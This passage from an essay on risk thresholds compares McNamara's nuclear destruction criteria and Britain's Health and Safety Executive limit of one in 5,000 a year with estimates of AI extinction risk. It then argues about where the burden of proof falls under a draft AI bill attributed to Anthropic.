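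McNamara had no evidence that Soviet leaders would risk losing 15% of their people but not 20%, and in 1965 he had set the threshold at a quarter to a third. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked for him, explained in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) that the figures reflected diminishing returns. They calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill 30% of the population and destroy 76% of industry. Another 400 would raise the death toll to 39% of the population but industrial damage to only 77%. The threshold therefore depended largely on what the weapons could do.

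The result was close to the 50 million American deaths that McNamara had told Kennedy were unacceptable, and within the range that Kahn's audiences had called acceptable. It sounds more bloodthirsty than anything in Anthropic's draft because it is a number of people a government planned to be able to kill. Yet McNamara used it partly as a limit, to turn down generals who wanted more missiles, so a threshold that sounds monstrous can still restrain people if they stop once they reach it.

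### One in 5,000 a year

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates dangerous workplaces, also uses California's number, 50 deaths, in a threshold. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at once should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. Unlike Anthropic's "imminent risk", this criterion specifies a probability as well as a death toll.

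The regulator also insisted that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable", so that the number would not be read as permission. A chemical plant with a one in 6,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 people is below the limit, but its operator must still make it safer until further improvements would cost grossly more than they are worth.

Hubinger's estimate can be put on the same scale. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone over ten years and the risk is the same every year, the chance of surviving each year is the tenth root of 0.9, or 98.95%. The yearly risk is then 1.05%, and the British limit is 0.02%:

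1.05% ÷ 0.02% ≈ 52

So the estimated risk is about 50 times as frequent as the regulator would tolerate for an accident that kills 50 people, and the loss would be 160 million times as large. Other people's estimates, also spread evenly over the years, give different results:

| Estimate of extinction by AI | Risk per year | Multiple of the British limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 10% over ten years | 1 in 95 | 52 |
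| Median AI specialist in 2022, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | 2 |
| Median superforecaster in 2022, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.25 |

The superforecasters' figure is within the limit, but the limit was set for 50 deaths. If the tolerable frequency fell in proportion to the death toll, the limit for 8 billion deaths would be one in 800 billion a year. No engineer could show that any technology was that safe, and the regulator never meant its criterion to apply to death tolls that large.

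The comparison is also slightly biased against AI, because the British limit applies to a single industrial site, while Hubinger's estimate covers AI as a whole. Fifty-two sites, each exactly at the limit, would together have such an accident about once a century, which is about as often as Hubinger's estimate implies for extinction. The two risks would then differ only in the size of the loss.

A bigger difficulty is that people arrive at the two probabilities so differently. Engineers can base a chemical plant's accident frequency on records of failed parts, while Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate with no calculation behind it, so dividing it by the British limit can't show that AI is 50 times too dangerous. But anyone who believes the 10% is committed to thinking that AI companies are running a risk Britain would not accept from a refinery, and that would still be true if the estimate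 were ten times too high.

In Britain, the operator of a large chemical site has to show in a written report that it has taken all the measures necessary to prevent a major accident. If those measures are seriously deficient, the authorities must stop the site from operating. An operator who said that nobody could estimate the risk would not be allowed to open the plant. Anthropic's draft put the burden of proof on the government instead, so if nobody could estimate the risk from a model, the government would probably lose in court and the company could release the model.
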